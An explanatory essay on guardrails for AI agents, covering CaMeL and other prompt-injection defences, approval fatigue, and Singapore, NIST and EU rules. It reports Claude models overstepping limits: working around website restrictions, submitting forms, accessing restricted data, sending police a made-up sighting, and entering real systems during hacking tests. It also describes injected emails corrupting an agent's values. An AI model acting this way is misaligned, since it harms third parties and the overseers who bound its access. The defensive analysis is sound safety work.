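1. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the whole task.
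2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and web pages and extracts the values the program needs.
3. An interpreter runs the program and stores each value with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the call, its inputs and their tags, and then allows or denies it.

Suppose an employee writes, "Order the toner Marta asked for in her email and send her the confirmation." The planning model writes a program that finds the email, gets the product code, places the order and sends Marta the confirmation. The planning model never receives the text of the email, so a sentence hidden there cannot add a step to the program, such as forwarding the order history.

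The sentence could still corrupt a value, for example by tricking the second model into extracting a false delivery address, which the program would then put into a legitimate order. The tags are there to prevent this. If the policy accepts only addresses from the firm's own records, it denies the order because this address is tagged as coming from an email. No model has to recognise the attack, so rewording the sentence does not help the attacker.

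CaMeL does not check whether trusted or permitted information is true. If the email gives the wrong product code, the system orders the wrong toner, because the employee relied on the email for that choice. Somebody also has to write the policies, and a policy that accepts addresses from any source does not protect against a false address.

### What the protection costs in completed tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that a system defended by CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, a drop of about one-twelfth.

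Later tests found that CaMeL caused a much larger drop in completed tasks. Ma and colleagues judged it the most effective of the ten defences they tested, but it also reduced completed tasks the most on four of five models. PIGuard reduced them by a quarter to a half on every model, so CaMeL must have reduced them by at least a quarter on those four. The researchers used only some of AgentDojo's task sets and mostly small, cheap models, which are probably worse at writing a correct program before they have any data. A company should therefore measure the drop with its own model and tasks instead of relying on either result.

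Much of the loss comes from the order of the steps. An ordinary agent can open a file and find that the price is in the third column, but CaMeL's planning model has to be given the layout in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, found that the agents needed a full description of what each tool returns to be reasonably useful. The paper treats writing these descriptions as a modest, one-time job. That seems fair for a firm with ten internal tools, but nobody can document every website an agent might visit. A request to carry out the tasks on a to-do list is harder still, because the plan depends on text that the planning model is not allowed to read.

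Other designs give up some of CaMeL's strictness to keep more of the agent's usefulness. The table compares five of the defences that Ma and colleagues tested:

| Defence | Method | Loss of completed tasks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Classifier removes suspicious text | A quarter to a half | 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini |
| DRIFT | Plan limits the tool calls, and a model looks for conflicting instructions | 18 points on GPT-4o-mini, 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini |
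| Progent | Policy based on the request limits the tool calls | Up to 7 points | 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini |
| ROPE (2026) | Sensitive values must trace back to the user | Up to 7 points | At most 11% for any kind of task |
| CaMeL | Separate planning model, tagged values and policies | Largest on four of five models | Strongest protection overall |

ROPE looks like the best compromise in this comparison. Like CaMeL, it tracks where values come from, but it fails far fewer tasks. But Ma and several of the other researchers also designed ROPE, so independent researchers need to confirm the result.

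*AttriGuard* (2026) instead tests what caused each tool call and blocks the call if the cause was something the agent read rather than the user's request. The paper reports near-perfect protection on AgentDojo with almost no loss of completed tasks, which would be better than any row of the table. But those figures come from fixed attacks, against which PIGuard also looked perfect. In *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), an unprotected agent became steadily more vulnerable as the attacker made more attempts, so a test that allows only one prepared attack can greatly overstate how well a defense works.

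CaMeL normally checks each call as the program reaches it, so the program may complete several steps before reaching a forbidden one. CaMeLoT also checks the whole plan before it runs, using temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. The purchasing firm could write a rule requiring a stock check before every order.

Whether a loss of 7 points is acceptable depends on what happens to the failed tasks. If the firm's agent handles 100 orders a day and passes the seven additional failures to a clerk who needs ten minutes for each, the protection adds a little over an hour of work a day. A loss of 35 points would add nearly six hours, and the agent might no longer be worth using.

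### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Agents can also exceed their limits when nobody attacks them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including sites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Among other things, it submitted forms it should not have and accessed restricted data. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, saying "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". A filter for dangerous language would not have flagged that sentence.

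Claude was doing ordinary work such as searching the web, collecting data and filling in forms. In most cases it could not finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. A Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), says Anthropic calls this behaviour "persistence". Developers normally want some persistence, because an agent that gives up at the first error message is not very useful.

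Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were less serious than the earlier incidents in which its models had gained access to outside organisations' systems. It still suspended live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The suspension makes those evaluations less informative, because tests on a copy of the web cannot fully show how an agent behaves on the real one.

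Separating instructions from data, as CaMeL does, protects users from strangers who plant instructions. It would not have prevented these actions, because the user made the request and the model added the unwanted step. Only a policy that covered that step, such as a ban on submitting forms to outside websites, would have stopped it.

### Limits set by instruction and by the environment

A company can tell an agent in writing not to submit forms, or it can give the agent a browser that can't submit them. The written instruction takes little effort and can include exceptions and rules that are hard to code, such as "don't bother people unnecessarily". But the model has to interpret it, and may give it less weight than finishing the task.

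According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thought it might have avoided some failures if the tasks had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. It added that vague tasks come up every day in real use, so it also relies on training and classifiers. But Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, reports that Anthropic did not yet consider its alignment training sufficient for skills such as search and computer use.

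Limits in the environment do not depend on the model's interpretation, but they fail if someone misconfigures them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during hacking tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet. The instructions may have made matters worse, since a model that mistakes a real company's server for part of a simulation has less reason to leave it alone.

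The company also had trouble finding out what had happened. Its first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, missed a set from tests that turned out to have had internet access. It found the fourth incident only when it prepared transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator, and then widened the search to about 481 million. An engineer could have checked for internet access before the tests by trying to open a website.

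Gaps in an agent's restrictions are more dangerous when the agent is persistent. If each alternative route has a 2% chance of being open by mistake, an agent that stops after one refusal rarely gets through, but one that tries 30 independent routes has about a 45% chance of finding at least one open. Blocking a single action is therefore not enough if the agent can keep trying others.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has added as a guardrail. It checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Like any classifier, it will miss some attempts, so it works best as a backup for a network connection that is actually closed.

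The purchasing firm should likewise put the limits that matter most into the payment system, where the agent can't alter them, and use instructions for preferences such as choosing recycled paper. It should also test the limits by having someone try to order from an unlisted supplier.

### Approval fatigue

Asking a person to approve every action may be less safe than it looks because, like the bank's clerk checking payments, the reviewer may stop reading when nearly every request is fine. Suppose the firm's agent proposes 400 orders a week, of which four are wrong, and a clerk has one hour a week to review them (these numbers are invented). If she must approve all 400, she has nine seconds for each and might catch one of the four errors.

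Now suppose rules send her only the 40 most unusual orders, such as first purchases of a product, and these include three of the four errors. She has 90 seconds for each order. If she catches 80% of the errors she reviews, she stops 2.4 a week on average. That is more than twice as many in the same hour, although the fourth error goes through without review.

Having a clerk approve selected orders from an AI agent works only if the rules select the right ones. A fraudster who learns the criteria will imitate a routine purchase, so the firm should add a few random orders to the clerk's list. The approval screen should show the supplier, amount and address taken directly from the order. If the agent summarizes the order instead, a hidden instruction can influence both what the agent buys and what the clerk reads.

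There is little good evidence on how quickly people's attention declines when they supervise agents, so companies should measure it. The firm could plant mistakes and count how many the clerk catches, as the CV-screening company could do with its recruiters.

### What officials expect

Singapore published the first government framework written specifically for AI agents on 22 January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Under the framework, organisations should assess and bound the risks upfront, make humans meaningfully accountable, implement technical controls, and enable end users to act responsibly (Baker McKenzie, 2026). For the purchasing agent, the supplier list and the spending limits could be ways to bound the risks upfront. The framework also recognises automation bias as a risk (ypyl, 2026, *Singapore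 Launches Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*), so relying on a tired clerk's approval would go against its intent.

Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. This gives a company a reason to follow the framework even without a fine for ignoring it. If an agent orders €30,000 of gift cards, the company will have to explain why there was no limit on the agent's spending.

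The United States has begun with technical standards. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its three strands are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). NIST also asked for information on how to secure agents and for comments on a paper about their identity (Pillsbury, 2026). Identity matters for guardrails because a supplier that receives an order needs to know which company's agent sent it and what that agent may buy. Pillsbury expects that such standards could later influence procurement requirements and financial supervision, which would give them force without a new law.

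The EU's high-risk rules have no separate category for agents. The European Commission's draft classification guidelines treat several AI systems that together influence a decision about a person as one system, and Mondaq notes that this extends to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. For example, if a company uses one agent to collect CVs, another to score them and a third to invite the best candidates to interviews, it cannot claim that the first and third are merely office software. Freshfields describes a narrow exception for components that are genuinely separable, do only procedural or preparatory work, and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

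Judging the whole system makes sense for agents because steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together. It also prevents a company from escaping the rules by adding an approval button. According to Arthur Cox, a high-risk system needs human oversight to comply with Article 14, but having that oversight does not change its classification.

The purchasing agent would normally fall outside the high-risk category, however many agents it consists of, because buying printer paper is not on the list of sensitive uses. The high-risk rules therefore don't require the firm to set a €500 limit or any other limit.
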